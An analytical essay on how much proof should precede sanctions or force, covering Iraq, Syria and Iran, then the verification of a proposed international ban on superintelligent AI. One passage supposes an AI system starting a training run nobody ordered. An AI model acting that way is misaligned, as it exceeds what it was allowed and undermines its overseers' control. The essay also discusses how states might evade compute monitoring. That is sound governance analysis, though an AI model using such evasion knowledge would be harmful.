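In resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, the Council decided that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes and had to cooperate fully with new inspections. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach. Iraq therefore had to show what had become of weapons it had once owned, and gaps in its account counted against it even if inspectors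 found no weapon.

Council members disagreed about what would follow a further breach. The United States and Britain argued that it would revive the Council's 1990 authorisation of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. France, Russia and China maintained that the resolution did not automatically permit war. Britain's Attorney General, Peter Goldsmith, advised on 7 March 2003 that the British argument would need "hard evidence" of Iraqi non-compliance. A week later he asked Tony Blair's office to confirm that Iraq was in breach, and it did. The official British inquiry into the war reported in 2016 that it was unclear on what grounds Blair had reached that view.

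### The American claims and the inspectors' reports

Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented his government's case to the Council on 5 February 2003. He told members that his statements were facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence, "not assertions". Hans Blix, who headed the UN inspectors, and ElBaradei, for the IAEA, reported several times before the invasion. Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned its scientists. It published its main conclusions in the autumn of 2004.

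| Subject | Powell, February 2003 | Inspectors before the war | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 100–500 tons of agent | Old stocks unaccounted for, none found | Stockpile destroyed in 1991; only scattered old munitions left |
| Biological weapons | Mobile production plants | No evidence of such plants | No such plants found |
| Nuclear weapons | Aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | Tubes apparently for rockets; no sign of a revived programme | Programme ended in 1991 |

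The biological claim relied heavily on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had invented his story. Powell also showed satellite pictures of vehicles at a munitions depot and interpreted the activity as a clean-up before an inspection. Blix told the Council nine days later that the movements could just as easily have been routine.

In January, Blix complained that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament, and his team found a missile that exceeded the permitted range and a few empty chemical warheads. But by mid-March they had carried out 731 inspections without finding any stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Blix asked for a few more months, and the invasion began on 20 March.

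### How missing records became existing weapons

Blix's most striking figure was about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. An Iraqi air force document recorded that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs during its war with Iran in the 1980s, but Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. The 1,000 tonnes was the amount of agent that the other 6,500 bombs would have held.

That calculation is a material balance like those the IAEA draws up for uranium, but it relies on much worse records. Iraq might have kept the 6,500 bombs or destroyed them without a record, or an officer might have left some raids out of the document. Blix warned on 14 February that one "must not jump to the conclusion" that the agent existed, though he could not exclude that it did.

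Powell treated Iraq's failure to account for material as evidence that it still had chemical weapons. He listed missing shells, empty munitions and chemical ingredients, enough in his view to raise Iraq's stockpile to as much as 500 tons of agent. In the same speech he gave a "conservative estimate" that Iraq currently had between 100 and 500 tons, a range that American intelligence agencies had also used in October 2002. The agencies had other reports too, but a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

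With no weapons or records, Iraq would have answered the inspectors about as badly as if it had been hiding weapons. Its poor answers therefore breached the resolution but were weak evidence that it had weapons. The inspectors' failure to find any was better evidence that it had none, though not conclusive. An official who was 90% sure that Iraq had stocks, and who thought inspectors had a 30% chance of missing them, should have been only about 73% sure after the inspectors found nothing. American and British leaders expressed no less certainty in public.

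RUSI points out that the IAEA had failed to discover the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, which damaged its credibility in Washington. ElBaradei's conclusion in 2003 was nevertheless correct. Saddam Hussein also contributed to the mistake by leaving it unclear whether he had weapons, in order to deter Iran, and the Survey Group learned that he had misled some of his own generals. The rule in resolution 1441 gave Iraq a strong reason to cooperate and was a reasonable basis for further inspections or sanctions, but it was a bad basis for an invasion because a government cannot produce records it never kept.

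### Syria: strikes before findings

The United States was right that sarin had been used in Syria in April 2017, but it took military action before any international body had confirmed this. Sarin killed people at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April. In the early hours of 7 April, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase, and it published a short summary of its intelligence only on 11 April. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission confirmed the use of sarin at the end of June, and the Joint Investigative Mechanism found the Syrian government responsible on 26 October.

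The choice of target was harder to justify from the evidence available then. In its October report, the Mechanism said it had no specific information confirming whether a Syrian Su-22 from Shayrat had bombed Khan Shaykhun. Strong indirect evidence for the choice came only in 2020, when the OPCW traced sarin attacks on Ltamenah, a few days before the one on Khan Shaykhun, to the same base.

After the Douma attack of 7 April 2018, the United States proposed a new investigative body with the power to name those responsible, and Russia vetoed it, according to al-bab. On 13 April the White House said it "assesses with confidence" that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. It cited a significant body of information on chlorine and "some additional information" on sarin. American, British and French forces struck Syria the next day, a week before OPCW inspectors first entered Douma.

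The OPCW's later findings supported the White House on chlorine and on the perpetrator, but not on its weaker claim about sarin.

Evidence that Syria had attacked Douma did not show what was inside the buildings the three governments bombed. One was a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, which the Americans described as a site for developing and producing chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors visited it twice in 2017 and reported no activity that broke the convention. In late 2018, after the strike, they detected a chemical there that the convention restricts. The detection gave some support to the suspicion but did not show that anyone was making weapons at Barzah at the time of the strike.

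Britain was unusual in publishing a standard of proof for its own military action. It claimed a right of humanitarian intervention that most governments reject, and one of its conditions was "convincing evidence, generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme humanitarian distress. There was plenty of such evidence about the Syrian war, but the condition does not mention who caused the distress. If Britain had required the same general acceptance for its claim that Syrian forces had gassed Douma, it would have had to wait, because Russia disputed the claim and inspectors had not started work.

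The three governments would have had to wait nearly five years for a formal attribution. They could have waited a few weeks for samples and interviews, which might have kept the sarin claim out of their case. But they wanted to deter further chemical attacks, and delaying a strike reduces its deterrent effect.

### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran a few hours after the Board's vote of 12 June 2025, but the vote did not prompt the war. Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations the previous November and had first planned to strike in April. The resolution was still useful to Israel. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danon (2025) sent the Security Council a letter in which Israel's foreign minister cited the Board's finding of noncompliance and "reliable intelligence" that Iran had significantly accelerated secret work on nuclear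 weapons in recent months.

That finding supported only the letter's accusation that Iran had obstructed inspectors, because the Board had not found any current weapons work. Alvira notes reports that Israel nevertheless used the finding as a reason for war.

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that American intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one (*Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*, 2025). In June President Donald Trump publicly disagreed. Gabbard then said that she and Trump agreed, because Iran could finish a weapon within weeks to months if it chose to. Her March testimony concerned Iran's decisions and her June statement its capability, so both could be true, but neither showed that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

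Grossi drew a similar distinction. *IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons* (2025) quotes him telling CNN that the agency had no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon". The agency had said much the same about a structured programme in its May report, though the headline makes his statement sound like a retreat. *UN nuclear chief says Iran has material to build bombs* (Owen and Tobin, 2025) reports his view that Iran had enough material for several warheads, but that this "should not be equated with a nuclear weapon". According to News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report 'hardly' justification for attack on Iran*, he also said that the agency's report could hardly be a basis for military action.

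Israel's claim about recent months was therefore unproved, but the other statements do not refute it. Israel's intelligence may have been newer than Gabbard's testimony, and IAEA inspectors would probably not notice a few physicists working on a warhead design. Netanyahu argued that Iran, if not stopped, "could produce a nuclear weapon in a very short time", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. Iran's highly enriched uranium made that quite plausible, but its intent to build a weapon was disputed, and Israel did not publish evidence of intent that outsiders could check.

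On 22 June 2025 the United States joined Israel's attack on Iran, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025) justifies the bombing as collective self-defence of Israel and does not mention the IAEA. It refers to Iran's "potential development" of a weapon, a more cautious claim than Israel's. Iran replied in a letter published by the United Nations (2025) that the self-defence claim was "legally unfounded".

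### Iran, February 2026

The case for an urgent nuclear threat was weaker by the second attack, though inspectors also knew less. *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, which opposes the war, estimates that before June 2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week and could have built warheads within about six months. The first strikes had apparently disabled both of Iran's operating enrichment plants. Most of its 60% enriched uranium was probably buried in the tunnels at Isfahan, and the association saw no evidence that Iran was trying to dig it out.

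American officials gave several reasons for attacking on 28 February. Trump cited an attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme. Marco Rubio, his secretary of state, argued that Israel was about to attack and that Iran would then hit American forces. An unnamed official told reporters that Iran's nuclear ambitions were the ultimate threat and its conventional missiles the short-term one. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) described the missiles as a shield for efforts to "reconstitute" the nuclear programme.

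A week later, Gabbard's written statement to the Senate said there had been no efforts since June to rebuild Iran's enrichment capability (quoted in Hall and Schneid, 2026). She left that out at the hearing, where she said Iran had been "trying to recover" from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Both statements could be true if Iran was clearing rubble or securing sites without restoring its centrifuges. But a senator who heard only the spoken version would have missed the sentence that most weakened the president's case.

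Grossi told reporters on 2 March that "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons" (United Nations, *IAEA / GROSSI BOARD OF GOVERNORS*, 2026). He added in a post that Iran's uranium stock and its refusal of full access were causes for serious concern (Mammadov, *No evidence of Iran building nuclear bomb*, 2026). These statements were more careful than his remark to Rudaw the previous October that "there is no nuclear weapon program because we have been inspecting". When he made that remark, inspectors had not seen the bombed plants for about four months, so he could vouch only for the period before June.

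Governments on both sides overstated the agency's conclusions. At the Security Council on 28 February, Russia's representative recalled the false American claims about Iraq and said that IAEA reports had never indicated that Iran might be developing nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *10112th Meeting (PM)*. The agency had described such work in 2011 and 2015, most of it from before 2004. The comparison with Iraq also has limits, because Iran did have the enriched uranium.

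The attacks on Iran made its nuclear activities harder to verify. When Israel struck in June 2025, inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of Iran's estimated stock of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, according to the Associated Press, but inspectors have not been able to make one since. Investigators could eventually search everywhere in Iraq because an occupying army let them, but nobody has been able to do that in Iran, so the claim that Iran was secretly accelerating its work remains untested.

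### The proof required for self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments, including the American one, also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. Even a proven treaty violation is neither an actual nor an imminent attack. A state claiming self-defence has to prove that there is such an attack, who is behind it, and that force is necessary to stop it.

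The International Court of Justice considered a claim of self-defence in *Oil Platforms*. American forces had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after missile and mine incidents that the United States blamed on Iran. The Court found the evidence insufficient to hold Iran responsible for those incidents. It also doubted that the strikes were necessary, because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms. The Court still rejected Iran's claim for compensation because the attacks had not infringed the trade treaty under which Iran sued.

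The judges did not say how much proof would have been enough, and one of them, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised them for that in a separate opinion. A government can tell from the judgment that "highly suggestive" evidence of a mine is too little, but not whether it needs evidence that is clear and convincing or close to certain.

In her 2002 article *Evidence of Terror*, the American international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that a state must have clear and convincing evidence before using force in self-defence. A standard of more likely than not is too weak for an exception to such a basic prohibition, since almost half of the attacks it allowed could rest on a mistake. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would ask too much of a government that is under attack and has no power to search its enemy's territory. She also points to what governments say when they want support. In October 2001, for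 example, the United States told the Security Council that it had "clear and compelling information" about al-Qaeda's role in the September 11 attacks.

Her rule would prevent strikes like the one in August 1998, when the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, relying largely on a soil sample that it said contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The United States never released the sample for independent testing, and the evidence that the factory made anything but medicine has looked weak since. OPCW inspectors would not have accepted a single sample with no public chain of custody as proof of production.

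O'Connell's standard is hard to enforce because no judge reviews the evidence before an attack. The International Court of Justice decided *Oil Platforms* more than fifteen years after the first strike in that case. Intelligence agencies also have legitimate reasons to protect their informants, but governments can often disclose more than they do. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites, which other governments could judge for themselves.

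The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) avoids the question of proof in a different way, by arguing that the February attack continued an armed conflict that had been under way for years, or at least since June 2025. On this view, the United States did not have to show again that an Iranian attack was imminent, and the memorandum expressly declines to rely on imminence. It treats the truce after June 2025 as a pause because all sides were still preparing to fight.

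Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* argues that the American theory mixes up two sets of rules. The existence of an armed conflict determines how soldiers must behave, and capturing a single soldier can be enough to start one. Whether a state may go to war is a separate question that requires its own evidence of an attack. The article adds that Trump had declared an "Official END" to the June war, and that Iran's missile barrages against Israel in 2024 each followed Israeli attacks. It compares the American theory to excusing Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine because the two countries had been fighting since 2014.

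The reply is much stronger. The memorandum is right that negotiations do not cancel an existing right of self-defence. But if the theory were correct, a government that had once exchanged fire with an enemy could start a larger war years later without showing any new evidence. The theory also leaves in place the problem it was meant to avoid, because the United States would still have to prove that the original conflict began with an armed attack by Iran.

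### Whether a state can wait for proof

In October 2002, George W. Bush argued against waiting for final proof of an Iraqi bomb, warning that the "smoking gun" could be a mushroom cloud. The State Department's memorandum similarly argues in a footnote that the right of self-defence cannot require a state to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because by then a strike might come too late. It also notes that states develop such weapons in secret, so a victim might never get a clear warning.

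This is a good argument against a narrow definition of "imminent". Under the traditional test, which dates from a dispute between Britain and the United States in the 1830s, the need for self-defence must leave "no choice of means". A state facing a nuclear attack might reasonably act earlier. But how early a state may act and how sure it must be are separate questions. A government could have clear and convincing evidence, such as an intercepted order to assemble a warhead, a year before the warhead was finished. Secrecy makes such evidence hard to get, but it does not make weaker evidence more reliable. Iraq had also worked in secret, and the weapons Bush feared did not exist.

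The memorandum cites the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem, who listed factors for judging whether an attack is imminent, including its likely scale and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. Bethlehem requires a state to have "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent, but not to know where or how it will come. This standard is lower than O'Connell's, but an outsider still cannot apply it to Israel's claim about recent Iranian weapons work without seeing some of the intelligence.

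Waiting also carries risks. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. The United States voted for the resolution and cited the "absence of any evidence" that Iraq was planning an attack that could justify the strike. Ten years later, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. That discovery does not vindicate the strike, which may have caused the programme. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found, from Iraqi sources, that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit far more money and people to building a bomb in secret. If she is right, Israel set off the programme it feared by destroying a reactor poorly suited to making weapons.

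Just Security describes a broader claim, a "right to self-preservation", under which international law cannot stop a state from protecting itself against a threat to its existence. Each government would decide for itself whether it faced such a threat, with no standard of proof. Israel could invoke this right to justify military action against an Iranian nuclear weapon, and Iran, which Israel and the United States have now attacked twice, could equally invoke it to justify building one.

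## What inspectors would have to prove under an AI ban

No international ban on dangerous AI development is in force, but researchers have drafted one in enough detail to work out what its inspectors would have to prove. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to stop anyone building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. Under this draft, inspectors would usually have to prove something simple, such as an unregistered group of chips or a refused visit, rather than that a state was building such a system. It is much harder to establish what a computer calculated six months earlier, or on whose orders.

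### What the drafts prohibit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member would promise not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely wait for proof of that ability, so the draft adds limits on things that inspectors can count:

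- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetical operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), or put more than 10^23 into further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Training with more than 10^22 operations needs approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
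- Research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train is either banned or monitored. The same applies to work on more efficient AI chips.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, gives the same figures for the current draft.

The draft also deals with intent, which caused trouble in the Iranian case. Unauthorised development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors would have to prove only what someone did. But the same assumption would apply to a university that trained an oversized translation model without permission. The assumption is a reasonable basis for ordering the university to stop, but it is not evidence of what the university intended.

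A limit on operations is only a rough substitute for a limit on danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's figure. If that continued despite the research ban, a model trained lawfully three years into the treaty could match one that would have needed about 27 times the limit when the treaty began.

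A bill in the US Congress takes the opposite approach and defines banned systems by their abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), dated 23 September (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. This definition is closer to what people fear, but it would be much harder to apply in an international dispute. Inspectors would need access to the model itself, and a poor score might only mean that they had tested it badly. Experts could also disagree about whether existing models already qualify.

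AI was at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), but no treaty draft negotiated by governments appears to be public.

### The easiest breach to prove

| Breach | Rule in the MIRI draft | Difficulty of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing access | A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours | Very easy, because the inspectors are witnesses |
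| Running chips that inspectors cannot check | The operator must switch them off | Easy at a known site |
| Hiding a computing site | Members must declare every group above 16 H100s | Fairly easy above 10,000 chips, hard below 100 |
| Training above the limit | No more than 10^24 operations | Hard without the operator's records |
| Doing banned research | No work that materially advances towards superintelligence | Hardest, unless an insider talks |

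Refusal of access is the easiest breach to prove, as it is under nuclear agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could define refusal as a breach, and that governments could also presume that the refusing state was hiding something worse. For AI, the presumption is weaker than the definition because a state could have other reasons to refuse. Companies guard their models and code closely, and armed forces have data centres that they would never show a rival.

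The rule on switching off chips closely resembles the "not able to verify" clause in nuclear safeguards agreements. If the treaty's technical staff cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the chips must be switched off. To establish a violation, inspectors then need to prove only that the chips are still running, which they can do with a power meter.

Both rules depend on somebody being allowed to send inspectors. The draft permits a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice, on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. That low standard, close to suspicion, suits a step meant to collect evidence. But the inspection also needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. Either could block a visit to its own territory, and the same rule would let it block a finding against itself. Under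 the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. The AI draft would be much stronger with that rule.

A hidden site matters even if nobody can prove what happened there, because at the largest sites a state could finish a banned training run and still admit inspectors within its 24-hour deadline. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would pass the training limit in less than three hours, 1,000 would need about 12 days, and 16 would need two years.

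### Evidence from outside a data centre

Scher and colleagues rate each kind of evidence by the size of site it would help foreign inspectors find.

| Evidence | Smallest site it helps find reliably | Can it show what the chips computed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | 16 H100s | No |
| Satellite images | About 10,000 | No |
| Electricity use | About 10,000 | Only roughly, with meters inside |
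| On-site inspection | About 100 | Partly, with instruments and records |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | Yes, if they worked on the project |

Sales records are a good starting point because few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine that TSMC needs. Inspectors could therefore draw up a balance like the IAEA's for uranium, subtracting the chips a state has declared or destroyed from those it has bought. They can count chips exactly, unlike uranium in a drum of waste. But sales records can miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

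Small gaps in such a balance can be dangerous. If a state had bought 5 million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 50,000 could pass the training limit in under six hours. But missing chips may also have burned out and been scrapped, just as Iraq turned out to have destroyed its missing weapons without keeping records. To avoid a similar mistake, the draft bars members from destroying AI chips without supervision and counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. These rules would not help inspectors account for chips discarded before the treaty began.

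Satellite images and electricity data work well for finding the biggest sites. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the substations and waste heat are visible from above. However, an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant can use as much power, and most data centres are lawful. An image of an unregistered building with a large power supply is a good reason to visit it, but is not enough to establish a breach.

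Whistleblowers could reveal what pictures cannot. The draft would cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped them from reporting violations and oblige members to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for sites of every size above the threshold. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The second view is more convincing because, although one engineer with documents could settle a case, a lack of reports would prove very little. Asylum also gives people a reason to invent stories, and the Iraqi defector known as Curveball showed how much damage one such story can do.

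The treaty's technical body would have no spies of its own and would rely on members' intelligence agencies for most information about hidden projects. In a dispute between the United States and China, the accuser would therefore often supply the evidence, as American and Israeli intelligence did in the Iranian case. The body could at least insist on knowing whether two governments' reports came from the same source.

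### Evidence from inside a data centre

Inspectors could find a data centre without knowing what it is used for. The same chips can run an existing model for millions of users, which the draft permits, or train a new one, which it may not. A building full of AI chips therefore has many more innocent explanations than a secret enrichment plant does.

A training run also leaves inspectors little to sample. Uranium particles can last for years and traces of sarin for weeks, but a run leaves the chips unchanged. The operator's records and the model remain, but the operator can delete the records, and the model may fit on a pocket-sized drive.

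Even the model itself would be incomplete evidence of a violation. The number of operations used to train a standard language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass the draft's limit after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Inspectors could read the number of parameters from the model file, but not the number of tokens. They would also have to prove when the training took place, because companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025, and the treaty would not make those models illegal.

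Baker and colleagues examine how inspectors could get better evidence while a run is under way. Their options differ a great deal in how ready they are:

- Security features inside the chips could sign a record of the code and data that each chip used. This would be the most precise evidence. Existing features are unlikely to resist a determined state, and replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.
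- Devices attached to the network cables, or sensors that measure power, could show whether the chips were doing more work than the operator had declared. Engineers could fit some of them to existing chips, but they still have to solve technical problems and build and test the equipment.
- Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on their own chips and see whether they got about the same result. Nuclear and chemical inspectors cannot replay an event in this way. The method tests only runs that the operator has declared, and it needs further checks against faked records.
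- Whistleblower schemes, interviews and intelligence work could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how many violations they would catch.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules on advanced AI development can be verified and independently audited. That is plausible for a company that opens its records, but a state determined to hide a project is a much harder case. Baker and colleagues think such a state could probably evade the technical methods until engineers have made substantial progress.

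Another problem is that Baker and colleagues study ways to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, which is far more computing than MIRI's draft allows. At full speed, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would do nearly 40 times as many operations as the draft's limit, so a method could work as intended and still miss a breach. Measurement error makes this worse. If power sensors at a site with 100,000 H100s had a 5% margin of error, they could miss the work of 5,000 chips, which would pass the limit in a little over two days. The IAEA has the same difficulty at plants so large that a bomb's worth of material is within the measurement error. MIRI would have to raise the limit, accept that inspectors could not reliably detect breaches just above it, or slow the chips down. The draft does allow restrictions on the speed of connections between chips, and training depends on fast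 connections far more than ordinary use does, at least with the methods of 2025.

Banned research would leave even less evidence. A few people with ordinary computers could do some of it, and inspectors would have to judge whether an idea "materially" advanced AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. The best indirect proof would come from the approved runs. The draft limits these to a list of known techniques, so a new technique in the code would suggest that somebody had done research without permission.

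### What an alarm proves

Most of these methods would produce alarms that need interpreting. Suppose that 20 of a country's 1,000 data centres are breaking the rules, and that a test flags 90% of violators and 5% of the other sites. It would flag 18 violators and 49 innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is breaking the rules would be 18 in 67, or about 27%.

If inspectors then ran an independent test with the same error rates on the flagged sites, it would flag about 16 of the 18 violators and only two or three of the 49 innocent sites. The chance of a violation would be about 87% at a site with two alarms, compared with about 27% after the first alarm alone. Under most standards of proof, one alarm would justify an investigation, but a finding would require the second.

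| Assumptions | After one alarm | After two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of sites break the rules, tests independent | 27% | 87% |
| 2% of sites break the rules, second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms | 27% | 40% |
| 20% of sites break the rules, tests independent | 82% | 99% |

Two alarms are seldom independent, and even a moderate correlation between them removes most of the benefit of having two. An unusual but lawful computing job, such as a large weather simulation, might set off both the power sensors and the network devices. Both tests might compare their readings with the same mistaken declaration by the operator. Analysts who have received a tip about a building may study its satellite images until something looks suspicious, so the images are no longer independent evidence.

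Baker and colleagues describe their methods as "largely independent", which is fair in that fooling a power sensor does not stop a whistleblower from coming forward. But the same innocent activity could set off false alarms in more than one method. After one alarm, inspectors should look for a second test that would not raise an alarm for the same innocent reason. If the innocent explanation is a weather simulation, rerunning part of the declared job would be a far better check than another power reading.

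The table also shows why two governments could honestly disagree about the same alarm. A neutral state that initially put the chance of a violation at 2% would raise its estimate to 27%, while a rival that already distrusted the country and started at 20% would raise its estimate to 82%. The treaty's technical staff could reduce such disputes by publishing how often each test gives false alarms and letting governments apply their own starting estimates.

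The 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate used here are invented. Nobody yet knows the real rates, and only trials at working data centres could supply better figures. The test would probably catch a smaller share of real violators than it would in trials, because a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If the test caught only half of the violators, the chance that an alarm meant a violation would fall from 27% to 17%.

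### Who broke the ban

In Syria, investigators could be almost certain that someone had used sarin but less certain who. Inspectors would face the same problem under an AI ban, often with private companies involved. The MIRI draft bars each state from carrying out banned training runs and requires it to prohibit and prevent them by anyone else in its jurisdiction. Inspectors could therefore find a state in breach because a company on its territory had trained an illegal model, without showing that any official knew.

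That rule makes breaches much easier to prove, but it would not distinguish an ignorant government from a guilty one. A finding should state separately whether the run took place, whether the government failed to take reasonable steps against it, and whether the government ordered it. Evidence of a government order would have to come from contracts, payments, messages or witnesses. A very large site would also suggest that the government knew, since it can hardly overlook a building that uses as much electricity as a small city. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it inferred that Albania knew about the minefield in its waters.

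Rented computing complicates proof further. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in another, who remotely operates chips in a third. Under their draft, each state is responsible for the part that happens in its jurisdiction. The location of the chips would be the easiest fact to prove. The customer's identity would be harder to prove, because the account might be in an intermediary's name and the host country, which is itself under suspicion, would hold the payment records.

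Finding a banned model on a server would not prove who trained it. The server's owner might have downloaded, bought or stolen it. Analysts might recognise it as a descendant of a known model, just as chemists can link sarin to a particular stockpile, but that would not show who made the copy. Signed records from the chips would be better evidence, if engineers can make them secure.

An AI system might also start a training run that nobody had ordered. The draft has no separate rule for this case. The run would still exceed the limit, and the assumption that its aim was to create superintelligence would apply, even if nobody at the company expected it. A company that had ordered a run could falsely blame the AI system, and inspectors would struggle to disprove this because the company would control most of the records of the system's instructions.

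Inspectors could more easily establish what the company and the government did next. Under the draft, a state that discovers a run above the limits must report it and halt it until the technical body allows it to resume. The technical body would know whether a report had arrived, and inspectors could check whether the run had stopped. They would still need some evidence of when people noticed the run, such as internal messages or a sudden rise in the electricity bill.

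## How much proof should precede sanctions or force under an AI ban

Inspectors under an AI ban would often be unsure whether a state had broken it, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept before acting, which depends on the action. Inspecting an innocent data centre wastes some time and may expose a few secrets, while bombing one can kill people and start a war. A simple rule from decision theory gives a separate threshold of proof for each response. The rule works well for ordinary violations, but if a missed violation could kill everyone, it seems to allow war on faint suspicion.

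### The cost rule

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that another state is violating the ban. Let B be the benefit of acting against a guilty state, compared with leaving it alone, and C the harm of acting against an innocent one, again compared with leaving it alone. On average, acting does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

The table applies the rule to three responses, using invented values.

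| Response | Harm if the state is innocent (C) | Benefit if it is guilty (B) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Sanctions | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Force | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Inspection is assigned a high benefit because it may reveal a violation while there is still time to stop it peacefully. Force is assigned no more benefit than sanctions because a state can rebuild what was destroyed.

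If 20 of a country's 1,000 data centres break the rules, a single alarm at one centre puts the chance of a violation there at about 27%, which would justify an inspection but not sanctions. A second independent alarm at the same centre would raise the chance to 87%, which would justify sanctions but not quite force.

According to Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, the legal scholars Kaplan and Cullison independently developed this rule for criminal trials in the late 1960s. Kaplan assumed that convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, which gives a threshold of 91%. He left out the value of correct verdicts, which Tribe added in 1971 and which B and C include here. With the same ten-to-one assumption, plausible values for correct verdicts put the threshold anywhere between 55% and 95%.

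Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat a disease they have not confirmed. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria on a fairly low probability because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that the formula works only if the probability of the disease is independent of the value of the outcomes. A government makes a similar mistake if it considers a violation more likely because the violation would be more dangerous.

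Governments have to choose the rule's values themselves. If sanctions harm an innocent state twice as much as the table assumes, the threshold rises to 67%, and if they harm it half as much, it falls to 33%. An accuser may gain from crippling an innocent competitor's AI industry, so it will tend to set C too low. The rule is still useful for ranking responses, and a government that has to publish the values it uses will find it harder to change them for a particular enemy.

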